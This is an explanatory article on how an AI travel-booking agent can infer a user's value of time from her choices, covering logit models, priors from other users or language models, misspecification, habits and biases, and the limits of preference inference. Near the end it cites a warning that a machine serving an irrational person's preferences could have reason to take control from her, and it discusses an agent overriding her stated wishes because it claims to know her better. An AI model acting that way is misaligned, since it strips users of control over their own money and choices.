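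Economists developed their own models of sequential choice, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the two fields arrived at the same logit probabilities. Economists attribute the randomness in choices to things the person knows and the observer doesn't, while the common version of inverse reinforcement learning adds a reward for varied behaviour. If the person doesn't look ahead, both reduce to McFadden's original model, so Ana's choice between A and B is the simplest case.

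Preferences are harder to infer from choices when people plan ahead. Suppose Ana sees a fare on Monday but doesn't buy until Thursday. She may have been unsure about the trip, or she may have expected the fare to fall. An agent can't interpret the delay without assuming something about what she expected. More generally, as Ng and Russell pointed out, many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Rawat and Rust note that a reward function can fit everything someone has done and still predict the wrong behaviour once circumstances change. Observing the person in sufficiently different circumstances can narrow the possibilities.

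The method works at scale. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%, but it used far more data than any one traveller will ever produce.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

Inferring preferences from behaviour always requires assumptions about how the two are related, as AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains. The model above assumes that Ana trades money for time at a constant rate, that the error terms are independent, and that her tastes do not change between choices.

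Assuming that every minute is worth the same amount causes little error if the true value varies only slightly. When Buchholz and colleagues allowed each extra minute of waiting to matter more than the last, the added term was close to zero. Waits on Liftago averaged only about seven minutes, so this is weak evidence about the sixth hour of a journey.

A threshold distorts the estimate much more. Suppose Ana never takes a flight before 7 a.m., whatever it costs. She has bought B once, so the agent's average estimate is $46. For her next trip, the fast flight leaves at 6 a.m. and costs only $20 more than the slow one, and she buys the slow one. If the agent's formula includes only price and hours, the agent can attribute her choice only to a low value of time or an unlikely error. Its estimate drops to about $21, and next time it will buy flight A even if B leaves at noon.

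Ana refuses 6 a.m. flights but doesn't mind leaving at 7:15, so the agent needs to remove every flight before 7 a.m. first and use the logit model only on the rest. If it instead tried to explain her refusals with a penalty that grows steadily for earlier departures, it might settle on $40 for every hour before 9 a.m. It would then count $70 against a 7:15 flight, and it would still book a 6 a.m. flight that was more than $120 better in other ways. In his survey, McFadden mentions a related model by the psychologist Amos Tversky, elimination by aspects, in which people discard options feature by feature.

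Bayes' rule can also help the agent choose between the two explanations. Suppose Ana turns down three 6 a.m. flights, each of which would be $20 better for her even after the $120 charge. If the steady charge is right, she has a 27% chance of refusing each flight and about a 2% chance of refusing all three. If she has a strict 7 a.m. limit, she is certain to refuse them all, so the three refusals favour the limit by about 50 to 1. The agent can make this comparison only if it has considered a limit. Even then, it would not know whether she dislikes early mornings or has to take a child to school.

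Independence between options fails when some of them are nearly the same. McFadden gives the example of people split evenly between a pony and a bicycle. If a second bicycle that differs only in colour becomes available, about half of them should still choose the pony. The logit model predicts that only a third will, because it treats the second bicycle as a completely new option.

Airlines create the same problem when they sell one flight under two flight numbers. If A appears twice, the model's probability that Ana buys B when she values her time at $30 an hour falls from 62% to 45%, even though her choice hasn't changed. The agent then treats her purchase of B as stronger evidence than it is and raises its estimate to $49 instead of $46. It can merge exact duplicates, but similar flights need a model that lets their errors vary together. Hausman and Wise (1978), in *A Conditional Probit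 Model for Qualitative Choice*, proposed one that also lets tastes differ between people.

Errors can also persist from one choice to the next. Suppose Ana buys B on five trips because she collects miles with its airline, which the agent doesn't know. The agent treats the purchases as five separate pieces of evidence of how she values her time and becomes 91% sure that her hour is worth $60, even though all five have the same hidden cause. Rawat and Rust call the assumption that errors are independent over time restrictive, and say that researchers make it largely to keep the computation manageable.

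Tastes that change with the occasion can mislead the agent even when its records are correct. Suppose it starts again from its original prior and sees Ana buy B before a client meeting, when an hour is worth $60 to her, and A for a holiday, when an hour is worth $15. If it assumes that one value explains both choices, it estimates an average of about $25. At the original prices, it then buys A for every trip, just as it would under "buy the cheapest".

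## Starting with a new user

Ana's agent began by giving equal probability to $15, $30 and $60 as the value of an hour on an ordinary trip. That prior averages $35, above the $26.67 threshold, so an agent that had to book her first flight would buy B. If the prior had given the three values probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the average would have been $24 and the agent would have bought A. Computer scientists call it a cold start when an agent has seen none of the user's choices.

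The prior still matters after Ana's first choice. If she buys B herself, the agent's average rises to about $46 with the even prior, but only to $34 with the lower one. An agent can start with almost no assumptions, borrow a prior from other users or get one from a language model. It can also skip the prior and have a language model predict Ana's choices directly.

### Starting with almost no assumptions

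A standard uninformed prior centres every coefficient in the utility formula on zero, so it treats Ana as equally likely to enjoy a higher fare and to dislike one. This can make the agent's predictions worse than random guesses. Suppose two trains take an hour and a third takes five. If Ana liked long journeys, she would nearly always take the slow train, and if she disliked them, she would almost never take it. Averaging over the two cases gives the slow train a probability of about one half and each fast train about one quarter, so the agent would predict the slow train even though hardly anyone wants it.

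The three-value prior for Ana avoids this because it assumes she would rather arrive sooner. An agent that books travel can safely assume that about nearly everyone.

### Borrowing from other users

A hierarchical model uses many people's choices to estimate both the average preference and how much people differ. A new user starts at the average, and her estimate moves away from it as she makes choices. For a single number such as the value of time, the calculation is roughly:

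estimate = w × value her own choices suggest + (1 − w) × population average

w = s² / (s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the value of time across people, and e is the standard error of the estimate from Ana's own choices. Suppose the population average for ordinary trips is $40 an hour and s is $13. Four well-priced flight choices would give an e of about $7. If the estimate from those choices alone were $30 an hour, w would be about 0.8 and Ana's combined estimate would be $32. If people differed less, with an s of $5, the same four choices would give a combined estimate of about $37. Statisticians call this pull towards the average shrinkage.

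Danaf, Becker and colleagues (2019), in *Online Discrete Choice Models*, made this practical for apps. Their system re-estimates the whole population's preferences only occasionally, such as overnight, but updates each user's own preferences after every choice. They tested it on 10,000 simulated shoppers choosing between bunches of grapes. Using population preferences alone, the system gave the option a shopper chose next an average probability of 39.7%. Updating on three of the shopper's own choices raised this to 44.2%, and updating on seven raised it to 45.8%. Re-estimating everything took about 12 hours and did no better than the quick update. Unlike real shoppers, the simulated ones behaved exactly as the model assumed.

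Real customers' early choices can be valuable too. *The Value of Purchase History Data in Target Marketing* found that tailoring coupons to one observed purchase per household raised net coupon revenue by 50% more than giving every household the same coupon.

Other users' data can also show which preferences go together. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns these correlations from people with complete profiles, then uses a new user's answers to predict preferences the user wasn't asked about. If travellers who pay to avoid layovers also tend to pay for speed, an agent that sees Ana pay to avoid a layover can slightly raise its estimate of her value of time.

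A new booking service has no such data, but it could start from a published average. The FAA's *Treatment of Time*, guidance from the US aviation regulator, gives an average value of $36.10 per hour of air travel for personal trips and $63.20 for business trips, in 2015 dollars. Its range of $31.00 to $46.50 for personal trips reflects uncertainty about the average rather than differences between travellers. An agent that mistook this range for the spread among travellers would be almost certain that everyone on a personal trip should buy flight B. But Ana values an hour at $30 on an ordinary trip and $15 on holiday, both below the range.

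### Asking a language model for a prior

Arcanjo and colleagues designed Agentic-Priors for services that have no record of earlier users' choices. It gives a language model a description of the choice and, optionally, of the user. One prompt describes a Swiss woman aged 39 to 54 who commutes in second class, earns 50,000 to 100,000 francs a year and pays her own fare. The model has to estimate how many francs she would pay to save an hour of travel, and how much extra she would pay to go by train or car instead of a proposed high-speed line if time and cost were the same.

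The method asks for amounts of money because choice-model coefficients have no natural units, which leaves a language model with nothing to base their size on. Suppose it answers that Ana would pay $40 to save an hour. That fixes the ratio between the coefficients on time and price but not their size, so Arcanjo and colleagues add a rule that a price difference of one standard deviation changes utility by one unit. If the fares she sees have a standard deviation of $20, each dollar counts for 1/20 = 0.05 and each hour for 40 × 0.05 = 2:

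utility = −(0.05 × price + 2 × hours)

These coefficients become the centre of the prior. The method puts them on a common scale and gives each a standard deviation of 1, which is wide enough for a few choices to shift the estimate. The agent then updates the prior with Bayes' rule.

### How well each starting point predicts

Arcanjo and colleagues used seven sets of choices, covering Swiss intercity travel (including the proposed high-speed line, Swissmetro), everyday trips in London, new cars in the US and China, electric versus petrol cars, beer and credit cards. They set aside 100 random users from each dataset for testing and fitted the hierarchical models to the remaining 284 to 1,204 people. They held out three of each test user's choices to predict and revealed the others one at a time, repeating this in five different orders. The main language model was Qwen3-32B, a fairly small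 open-weight model, with its reasoning mode turned off.

The percentages below show how often each starting point predicted the right option before the agent had seen any of the user's choices. All except the uninformed prior had information about the user, such as age or the purpose of the trip.

| Dataset | Uninformed prior | Direct prediction by a language model | Prior from a language model | Prior from other users |
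|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swissmetro | 25.8% | 56.7% | 62.5% | 70.3% |
| London trips | 21.6% | 44.1% | 61.9% | 78.3% |
| Cars, US | 33.6% | 47.6% | 52.3% | 64.1% |
| Cars, China | 36.3% | 41.6% | 43.6% | 50.1% |
| Electric or petrol car | 48.5% | 49.4% | 53.5% | 66.0% |
| Beer | 35.1% | 48.3% | 48.2% | 54.0% |
| Credit cards | 51.0% | 56.1% | 62.7% | 74.5% |

The language model's prior beat the uninformed one on every dataset, by 5 to 40 percentage points. The two largest gains are slightly overstated because the uninformed prior did worse than chance on Swissmetro (35%) and London trips (25%), for the same reason it would pick the five-hour train. Those gains are still about 27 and 37 points when measured against chance. Data from other users gave even better results on all seven datasets, although the accuracy gap for beer was not statistically significant.

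An earlier method, *AutoElicit* (2024), has a language model act as a domain expert and state prior distributions for a model's parameters. Agentic-Priors was more accurate than AutoElicit on London trips, electric cars and beer, but less accurate on Swissmetro, where AutoElicit reached 69.3% accuracy.

For direct prediction, the same language model received the user's profile and the options, then gave a probability for each option. This method was never significantly more accurate than Agentic-Priors, and it was about 18 points less accurate on London trips. On four of the datasets, it also fell further behind as the user made more choices, even though the prompt included those choices.

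Other evidence on direct prediction is more favourable. In *TransMode-LLM* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini matched or beat trained classifiers at predicting how people would travel, using only descriptions of their trips. But *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) reports that language models reproduced how often people chose each feature much better than individual choices. Both results are plausible, because most people drive to work and a model that predicts driving will often be right without any information about a particular commuter. Stronger models than Qwen3-32B would probably narrow the gap, but direct prediction still wouldn't give Ana an estimated value of time that she could check or correct.

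A model's direct choices can also depend heavily on the prices it is shown. In *Valuing Time in Silicon*, Yan, Liu and Yin (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o rank sets of 13 driving options that differed in time, cost and whether there were trucks on the road. They then raised the prices while keeping the journey times the same. For a woman in her twenties with a degree who earns $25 an hour and is travelling on business, their fitted equations give a value of time of about $8 an hour at the lowest prices and $43 at the highest. People also value time more when prices are higher, but an agent that priced Ana's time this way would pay more to save an hour just because every fare was high. Agentic-Priors prompts the model for the value of time without showing it any fares.

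### What the prior is worth in data

Accuracy doesn't show whether a model was confident when it was wrong, so Arcanjo and colleagues also measured log-loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the option the person chose. A lower log-loss is better. For example, a probability of 50% gives a log-loss of 0.69, and 10% gives 2.30.

They then fitted hierarchical models to random surveys of 2 to 400 users and found how many users a survey needed to predict better than the language model's prior. Measured by log-loss, the number ranged from about 6 for cars in China to 38 for beer, with Swissmetro at about 10 and London trips at 18. Measured by accuracy, it was at most about 6 on every dataset except beer, where it was about 65.

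The low end of that range is less impressive than it sounds, because models fitted to a handful of people can be badly overconfident and therefore easy to beat. For cars in China, the language model's prior was "worth" about 6 users even though its log-loss was worse than the uninformed prior's.

The advantage over the uninformed prior also fades quickly. On London trips, electric cars and beer, one observed choice closed the gap in accuracy. On Swissmetro, US cars and credit cards, 2 to 4 points of the advantage remained after 6 to 12 choices. But if the agent buys all Ana's tickets from the start, it may never see her choose, and an error in the prior could affect her bookings for years.

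### Knowledge of the task and of the person

Arcanjo and colleagues also ran their method with the user's profile replaced by a generic phrase such as "a Swiss intercity traveller". On five of the seven datasets, the prior was worth about as many surveyed users, measured by log-loss, as it was with the profile. Most of its value therefore came from the language model's information about the task, such as roughly how much travellers pay to save an hour, rather than from its inferences about the individual user.

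Information about the user raised accuracy on London trips from 46.8% to 61.9%, and by about 7 points on Swissmetro and beer. Those profiles included facts closely tied to the choice, such as whether a Londoner had a driving licence or how much a shopper usually paid for beer. For credit cards, the profile contained only age, gender and income, and adding it lowered accuracy from 65.9% to 62.7%. Adding profiles of car buyers brought no significant gain, even though they also included practical facts, such as access to charging at home.

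Yan and colleagues found a similar limit in GPT-4o. It valued an hour at $7.92 on average when given options from a survey of human drivers, within the survey's inflation-adjusted range of $6.02 to $10.56. But raising the traveller's stated wage from $15 to $50 an hour increased the value only from $6.74 to $8.77. The value varied less with income and kind of trip than it does for people. GPT-4o is now an old model, so newer ones may respond more realistically.

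### How sure the language model should be

The spread of a prior determines how quickly the agent learns. Arcanjo and colleagues asked the language model for a plausible range around each number, but on Swissmetro they had to widen those ranges about 16-fold before the agent learned as fast as it did with their fixed spread. Before the first choice, accuracy was 4 points higher with the original ranges than with the fixed spread. But after six choices, log-loss had fallen only from 0.883 to 0.842 with the original ranges, and from 0.853 to 0.624 with the fixed spread.

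Suppose the language model estimates that Ana's hour is worth $60, with a standard deviation of $2. If her next four choices suggest $30, the shrinkage formula still gives more than $57. Widening the standard deviation 16-fold, to $32, would lower the result to about $31.

Asking the same question eight times didn't solve the problem. The answers varied too little, because their variation came from randomness in generating text rather than from doubt about the user.

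Language models' stated confidence is unreliable outside travel too. In *OpenEstimate* (2025), Renda, Ross and colleagues asked six models for probability distributions over 178 statistics, such as the average weight of American adults with particular health conditions. These priors were about as informative as five data points, and a model's confidence was only weakly related to its accuracy. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) notes that more reasoning effort made little difference. Even so, combining the priors with data usually gave better estimates than combining the same data with a flat prior. An agent can therefore use a language model's central guess, but it should set the spread some other way.

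### Choosing a starting point

A company with suitable records should use its other users' choices once it has a few dozen customers. In Arcanjo and colleagues' tests, a survey of 25 people gave an average at least as good as the language model's, measured by log-loss. The records need to include the same details as Ana's own history. Choices that people made themselves will become scarcer as agents take over more bookings.

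A new service without those records can use a language model's prior with a wide spread, and should check the central value against a published figure such as the FAA's. The check is useful because Gemma-3-12B, an older model that Arcanjo and colleagues tried, produced amounts of money so implausibly large that its priors had a worse log-loss than the uninformed prior on both Swissmetro and US cars.

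Direct prediction makes most sense for a single choice that is hard to break down into features, such as a choice between two hotels whose appeal comes mainly from their descriptions. An uninformed prior is useful mainly as a baseline for testing, or for a feature so unusual that neither the data nor the language model offers any guidance.

### The risk in guessing from demographics

An agent that knows Ana's age, job and education may treat her as typical of people who share them. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, using 1,000 people's answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of social values. Giving GPT-5.1 each person's demographic profile slightly raised the average correlation between its answers and theirs, from 0.584 to 0.613. But for 80.8% of people, the model's answers were closer than the person's own to the typical answers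 of their demographic group. When the researchers replaced the model's answers with those of another real member of the group, the figure was about 50%.

This isn't necessarily a mistake, because the group average is often the best guess when an agent knows only someone's group, and a hierarchical model starts there too. The guess does harm when the agent is too confident in it. Two travellers with identical profiles might value an hour at $15 and $60. An agent that was sure they both valued it at $35 would buy them both flight B and be slow to learn that one of them wanted A.

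Replacing the profile with a simulated conversation about careers or investments cut GPT-5.1's figure from 80.8% to 32.4%. The correlation with people's real answers also fell, to 0.539 for careers and 0.574 for investments, both lower than with no information. Zhong and colleagues see the drop from 80.8% as preserving individuality, but the answers became less typical without getting closer to the person's own.

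Guesses based on demographics can also be less accurate for some groups than others. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, asked 23 open-weight models to rate how polite, intimate or offensive texts were, with and without a demographic profile. Adding a profile tended to move the ratings towards those of real people in majority groups and away from those of people in minority groups. The same pattern may not appear in travel, since rating texts is very different from buying flights, but a developer who checked only average accuracy wouldn't notice if it did.

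For Ana's first booking, the agent can more safely rely on the purpose of the trip and who is paying than on her age or gender, because the first two bear directly on the choice. If it does use demographics, it should keep its prior wide enough for a few of her own choices to outweigh them. Income needs particular care, since an agent could spend more simply because a user seems rich.

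## Telling a preference from a constraint, a habit or a mistake

Ana's choices can correct a poor prior only if the agent interprets them correctly. Suppose her employer sends her to Chicago on an ordinary trip and its travel policy allows only the cheapest fare, so she books flight A. If the agent starts out treating $15, $30 and $60 an hour as equally likely values of her time, and ignores the policy, Bayes' rule gives them probabilities of 0.689, 0.305 and 0.005. The average estimate drops from $35 to about $20, so the agent will buy A again on her next ordinary trip, even if she is paying for herself and B would be $10 better for her.

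The logit formula gives Ana an 85% chance of buying A if her hour is worth $15 and less than 1% if it is worth $60. But under the policy, she was certain to buy A whatever her time was worth. The agent should therefore have multiplied all three prior probabilities by one, leaving the estimate at $35.

The agent often won't know whether a policy applied. If it thinks the chance is one half, it should average the forced and free cases, which gives Ana a 93%, 69% or 50% chance of buying A, depending on how much she values an hour. Its estimate of that value then falls only to about $31, and it still buys B for her next ordinary trip. Her purchase also raises the probability that there was a policy from 50% to 71%, since a policy makes buying A more likely.

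The agent should still obey the policy on work trips, even though it learns nothing from the policy about how much Ana values her time. A system that only predicts her next purchase can mistake the policy for her preference. It will correctly predict A for every work trip, then wrongly predict A when she pays for the trip herself.

### Other reasons for the same purchase

Ana may never have seen flight B, perhaps because she filtered the results by airline. If so, an agent can't infer from her choice of A how much she values her time.

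If someone else is paying, the estimate can be too high instead. Suppose a client covers Ana's fare and she buys B. The extra $80 costs her nothing, so there is about a 90% chance she would buy B even if her hour were worth only $15. Her purchase should raise the estimate from $35 to about $36, but an agent that assumes she paid would raise it to $46.

A temporary shortage of money limits a choice the way a travel policy does. If Ana has $200 until payday, she can't buy B for $260, so her choice is weak evidence of what she would do a week later. But if she is short of money all year, $80 would pay for things she needs more than three extra hours, and her reluctance to spend it reflects a real trade-off that the agent should respect.

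Habit can mislead the agent, as the air miles that kept Ana buying B did. Suppose she chose A once, then rebooked it four times from an old confirmation email without searching again. Counting all five purchases would make the agent 98% sure that she values an hour at $15, but she compared flights only the first time, and that choice alone justifies being only 69% sure.

She may also have been in a hurry and bought the first result without looking further. If A was at the top of the list and there was a one-in-five chance that she did this, the probability of $60 an hour should fall only to about 13%, rather than 0.5%.

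In *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine human travel agents and eight travellers who tried planning trips with Google's Gemini and Tripadvisor. The travel agents looked for ambiguities and helped clients settle conflicts between their needs, while the AI tools mostly responded to needs that travellers had spelled out. The travellers tried the tools in 2024, so current ones may do better. But a purchase history also leaves needs unstated, because it rarely includes the reason for a purchase.

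### Misjudged time savings

People can also be wrong about how much time an option saves. Driving 10 km at 40 km/h instead of 30 saves 5 minutes, while driving it at 110 km/h instead of 70 saves only about 3. Yet in an experiment described by Peer and Solomon (2012) in *Professionally biased*, people who had to choose between road improvements with these speeds preferred the second. This is called the time-saving bias, where people tend to underestimate the time they save by speeding up from a low speed and overestimate it from a high one. Peer and Gamliel (2013) suggest in *Pace yourself* that people don't recognise that each further increase in speed saves less time than the one before.

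The bias persists when people are driving. Eriksson, Svenson and Eriksson (2013), in *The time-saving bias*, had 12 people drive a route in a simulator at a set speed, then again fast enough to save exactly three minutes. The drivers had a speedometer but no information about time or distance. The two routes were 8.5 and 28.3 km long, and each took about 17 minutes at its set speed.

| Set speed | Average speed needed on second drive | Actual average speed | Time saved | Time drivers thought they saved |
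|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 36.4 km/h | 45.5 km/h | 6.14 minutes | 3.56 minutes |
| 100 km/h | 121.5 km/h | 113.5 km/h | 2.21 minutes | 3.25 minutes |

The drivers judged their average speeds accurately, so their error was in converting speed into time. The sample was small, at twelve people, but both differences from the three-minute target were statistically significant.

Experience doesn't seem to remove the bias. Peer and Solomon questioned 30 taxi drivers in Jerusalem during real trips, and 30 ordinary drivers about an imagined trip on the same route. Each driver estimated the average speed and how much time driving 10 or 20 km/h faster would save. Compared with the correct savings at that estimated speed, the taxi drivers' answers were too high by a factor of about 2.4 and the other drivers' by about 5.1.

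An agent can't correct for this by dividing everyone's estimate by 2.4, however, because people may also misjudge their own speed. The taxi drivers thought they were averaging about 69 km/h, but their receipts implied about 30. At their real speed, driving 10 km/h faster would have saved about 3 minutes, but they expected to save 1.5. Their estimate was too high for the speed they thought they were driving and too low for their real speed.

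The bias also appears to influence choices. In *Speeding and the time-saving bias* (2010), drivers with a stronger bias gave notably higher speeds when asked how fast they would drive. The bias affects spending too, according to studies by Bart de Langhe and Stefano Puntoni. Upgrading an internet connection from 5 to 25 megabits per second saves 21 minutes on a one-gigabyte download, but going from 25 to 100 saves only 4 more (Rotterdam School of Management, 2015). In one of the studies, people said what they would pay for a faster connection before and after experiencing the download time at each speed. Fewer were willing to pay for high speed afterwards (Puntoni, 2016, *Why twice as fast doesn't always mean twice the value*).

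Suppose Ana values her time at $30 an hour and pays a $3 toll to drive 10 km at 110 km/h instead of 70, because she thinks this will save her six minutes. It actually saves about three, so an agent that divides the toll by the true saving will conclude that she values her time at $58 an hour or more. If it uses that figure to choose flights, it will overpay for faster ones.

Flight listings probably cause less of this confusion because they show how long each journey takes, which makes the time saved easy to work out. An agent should be more cautious about learning from purchases that people compare by speed, such as broadband plans and printers.

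### Why behaviour alone can't separate wants from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an agent can't sort out all these causes by watching Ana without making further assumptions, even if it knows exactly what she would do in every situation.

Suppose the agent has seen so many of Ana's holiday bookings that it can predict them perfectly. She buys the faster flight whenever it costs less than $15 for each hour it saves. At least four explanations fit:

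| What Ana wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To save time, at $15 an hour | She always picks the better flight |
| To save time, at $60 an hour | She notices only a quarter of the time a flight saves |
| To waste money and time, with a wasted hour as good as $15 wasted | She always picks the flight she likes less |
| Nothing | She follows the $15 rule automatically |

All four explanations predict the same purchase for any pair of flights, so more bookings of this kind can't show which is right. But they give the agent different reasons to act. Buying B for her next holiday would leave her $35 worse off than buying A if the first explanation is right, but $100 better off if the second is.

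Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function, which describes what they want, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all their biases. Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function, so behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function. They prove it in one line by choosing a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants.

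Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do when several theories fit the data, doesn't reliably rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits Ana's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. A programmer can turn that description into an absurd explanation by adding only a few lines. For example, Ana might want nothing and just act this way, or she might be perfectly rational and want to do exactly what she does, including clicking on the first result when she is in a hurry.

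These absurd explanations are therefore among the simplest. A sensible account of a real person is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. Simplicity doesn't even settle the direction of her preferences, because reversing them all and having her choose what she wants least adds almost nothing to the program's length.

The argument relies on two assumptions. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so the result holds only for languages that can express these simple operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture rather than prove that sensible explanations are longer, citing evidence such as people's disagreements about what counts as rational. But the first theorem needs neither assumption. Even if the sensible explanation were short, the agent would still need a reason to believe that the short explanation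 was true.

*From Observation to Intervention* by Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about people who learn from experience. In the paper, a simulated user repeatedly chooses between options and learns which ones turn out well, while an observer sees only the choices. If a hotel is good half the time, but the user remembers 40% of the bad stays as good, that user will choose exactly like an unbiased user whose hotel is good 70% of the time. The observer therefore can't tell the two users apart.

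Biechy and colleagues also show that an observer can detect confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes, by making an option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user gives up on the option, but one with a strong enough bias keeps choosing it. The test doesn't work for every bias, and the observer has to know in advance what form the bias takes. It would also be wrong for Ana's agent to book her a series of bad hotels to see whether she noticed, and asking her is a much better way to intervene.

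### Assumptions and evidence that narrow the possibilities

People understand each other's preferences fairly well despite the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share "normative assumptions" that don't come from observation alone. For flights, some of these are easy to accept, such as that Ana would rather pay less and arrive sooner. With that assumption, the agent can reject explanations in which she wants to waste money or wants nothing. It still can't tell whether she values her time at $15 an hour and has good judgment or values it at $60 an hour and has poor judgment, so it also needs to know which errors are common and how large they tend to be.

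In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose assuming that people are resource-rational, meaning that they make sensible use of limited time and attention. Under this assumption, rebooking the same flight saves another search, and overlooking a cheap upgrade may be reasonable when checking takes longer than it is worth. An agent that assumes this treats some errors as more plausible than others, and gives more weight to choices that people thought about for longer. If Ana compared eight flights for twenty minutes before buying A, the agent should learn more from that than from a purchase she made in ten seconds.

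Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this may avoid the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised. It should certainly help with habit and inattention. But the agent still needs to estimate how much effort thinking takes Ana, and if its estimate is high enough, it can explain away almost any choice. Armstrong and Mindermann considered related ideas and thought they would be extremely difficult to apply in practice.

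Complaints and corrections can help the agent choose between the remaining explanations. Suppose it books A for Ana's holiday and she writes, "Why am I spending six hours on this?" If she valued her time at $15 an hour, A would be the better flight for her and she would have little reason to object. If she valued it at $60 but usually overlooked how long flights take, she would probably complain once she noticed. Corrections are especially informative when she gives a reason, such as "that was the only fare work would pay for". The agent should then remove that purchase from its evidence.

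The theorem applies to complaints too, since writing one is also behaviour. Someone who wanted the opposite of everything they said could write the same message. The agent has to assume that people usually complain about things they dislike, but this is much safer than assuming that every purchase is freely chosen and well informed.

How someone reaches a decision is also evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who has a strong poker hand and stays in the game against Bob. She may want to win his money and have calculated that her cards are probably better. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that his are better. Her move is the same in both cases, but her reasoning could reveal her aim. An agent can't see Ana's reasoning, but it may be able to see that she sorted flights by price and never opened the page for B.

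Researchers can also fit preferences and errors together. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for language models, which are useful to study because researchers can tell them what to prefer. The joint model predicted new choices better than a model that fitted only preferences, and better than one that fitted only errors and assumed the language models had the preferences they were told to have. *More Than Irrational* (2025) is more specific about the source of the errors. Its assistant estimates how much a user can remember and what they currently believe, so it can treat a strange choice as sensible given what the user has forgotten.

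Such models are probably the best option for an agent that already makes reasonable assumptions. But better predictions don't prove that a model has separated preferences from errors correctly. In the holiday example, $15 with perfect attention and $60 with a quarter of the attention predict equally well. To choose between them, the agent needs separate evidence about Ana's attention, such as whether she changes her mind when the agent points out the time saved.

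### Which preference the agent should serve

To call a purchase a mistake, the agent needs a standard to judge it by. Suppose Ana says she wants to spend less on travel and would rather take cheap flights, but she keeps buying B when she books ordinary trips herself. Over five trips, she spends an extra $400 and saves 15 hours. The agent could copy what she does, follow what she says, or try to work out what she would choose if she thought it over.

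The best argument for copying the user's choices is that she has to give something up when she chooses, but not when she says what she wants. Copying also means that a software company doesn't have to decide what is good for her. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared choices with instructions by giving AI agents either people's past choices between gambles or instructions the same people had written. People who showed more biases were harder to predict from either, especially from their instructions. This favours learning from choices for the people most likely to make mistakes. But the comparison measures how well the agent predicts people's choices, so it is less helpful for deciding what an agent should aim for.

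Following what Ana says has a different advantage, which is that she can explain what she is trying to do. She may be saving for a house, which the agent could not learn from a list of flights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences come from people's values and reasons, so a model that ignores those values and reasons is unlikely to extend the preferences to new situations in ways people would endorse. The money is also Ana's, and she would find it hard to control an agent that kept buying B after she had asked for cheap flights, on the grounds that it knew her better than she knew herself.

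The case for reflection is that people often do things they don't want to do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use the example of a party guest who eats a whole bowl of crisps. A host who takes this as a request for more might refill the bowl just as the guest is hoping someone will move it. In their model, a person has an impulsive self that reacts to whatever is in front of it and a long-run self that considers whether to continue. On a website that shows one item after another, the average length of a visit and its value to the long-run self are:

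length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value = (m − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

Here q is the chance that the long-run self wants another item after each one, and p is the chance that the impulsive self continues regardless. Each item the long-run self wants is worth m on average, and W is what the same time would be worth elsewhere. The formulas apply as long as the value is positive, because otherwise the person stays away.

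Suppose W is 1, m is 1.5, q is 0.8 and p is zero. The average visit lasts five items and is worth 2.5. If the site becomes more interesting and q rises to 6/7, the average visit lasts seven items and is worth 3.5. If the site instead becomes more tempting and p rises to 2/3, the average visit also lasts seven items, but its value falls to 0.5. The site can't tell from the length of visits which change has happened. If it kept increasing p to make visits longer, people would eventually stop coming.

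An agent that copied Ana's choices could repeat her mistakes. If she often buys seat upgrades when a countdown appears at checkout, the agent might buy them every time, even if she regrets them by the next morning.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume in their model, but do not show, that the long-run self's preferences are the person's real ones. This is easy to accept for crisps, but with flights it is less clear which self is which. The frugal Ana may be the thoughtful one, or she may just feel guilty about spending money she can easily afford. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly points out that people have preferences over different time horizons, and that it isn't obvious which of them an AI system should follow. The agent also can't observe what Ana would choose after reflection, so it might mistake its own opinion for hers. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a machine serving an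 irrational person's preferences could have a reason to take control away from that person.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept informed preferences as a partial solution, since someone who learns more can correct earlier mistakes. But people's values can also change without making them better informed. If Ana has a child and starts to care more about getting home early, neither her old preference nor her new one is a mistake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore reject preferences as the final aim for a general assistant and argue that it should instead meet the standards of a good assistant. These include admitting uncertainty, respecting the user's values, leaving hard choices to the user and refusing to harm others.

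Their objection is weaker for an agent that only books travel. They give travel planning as an example of a narrow task in which people are usually willing to weigh time against comfort, so learning a single score for each option can be reasonable. Relying on that score becomes riskier if the agent applies what it learned from flights to Ana's job or family.

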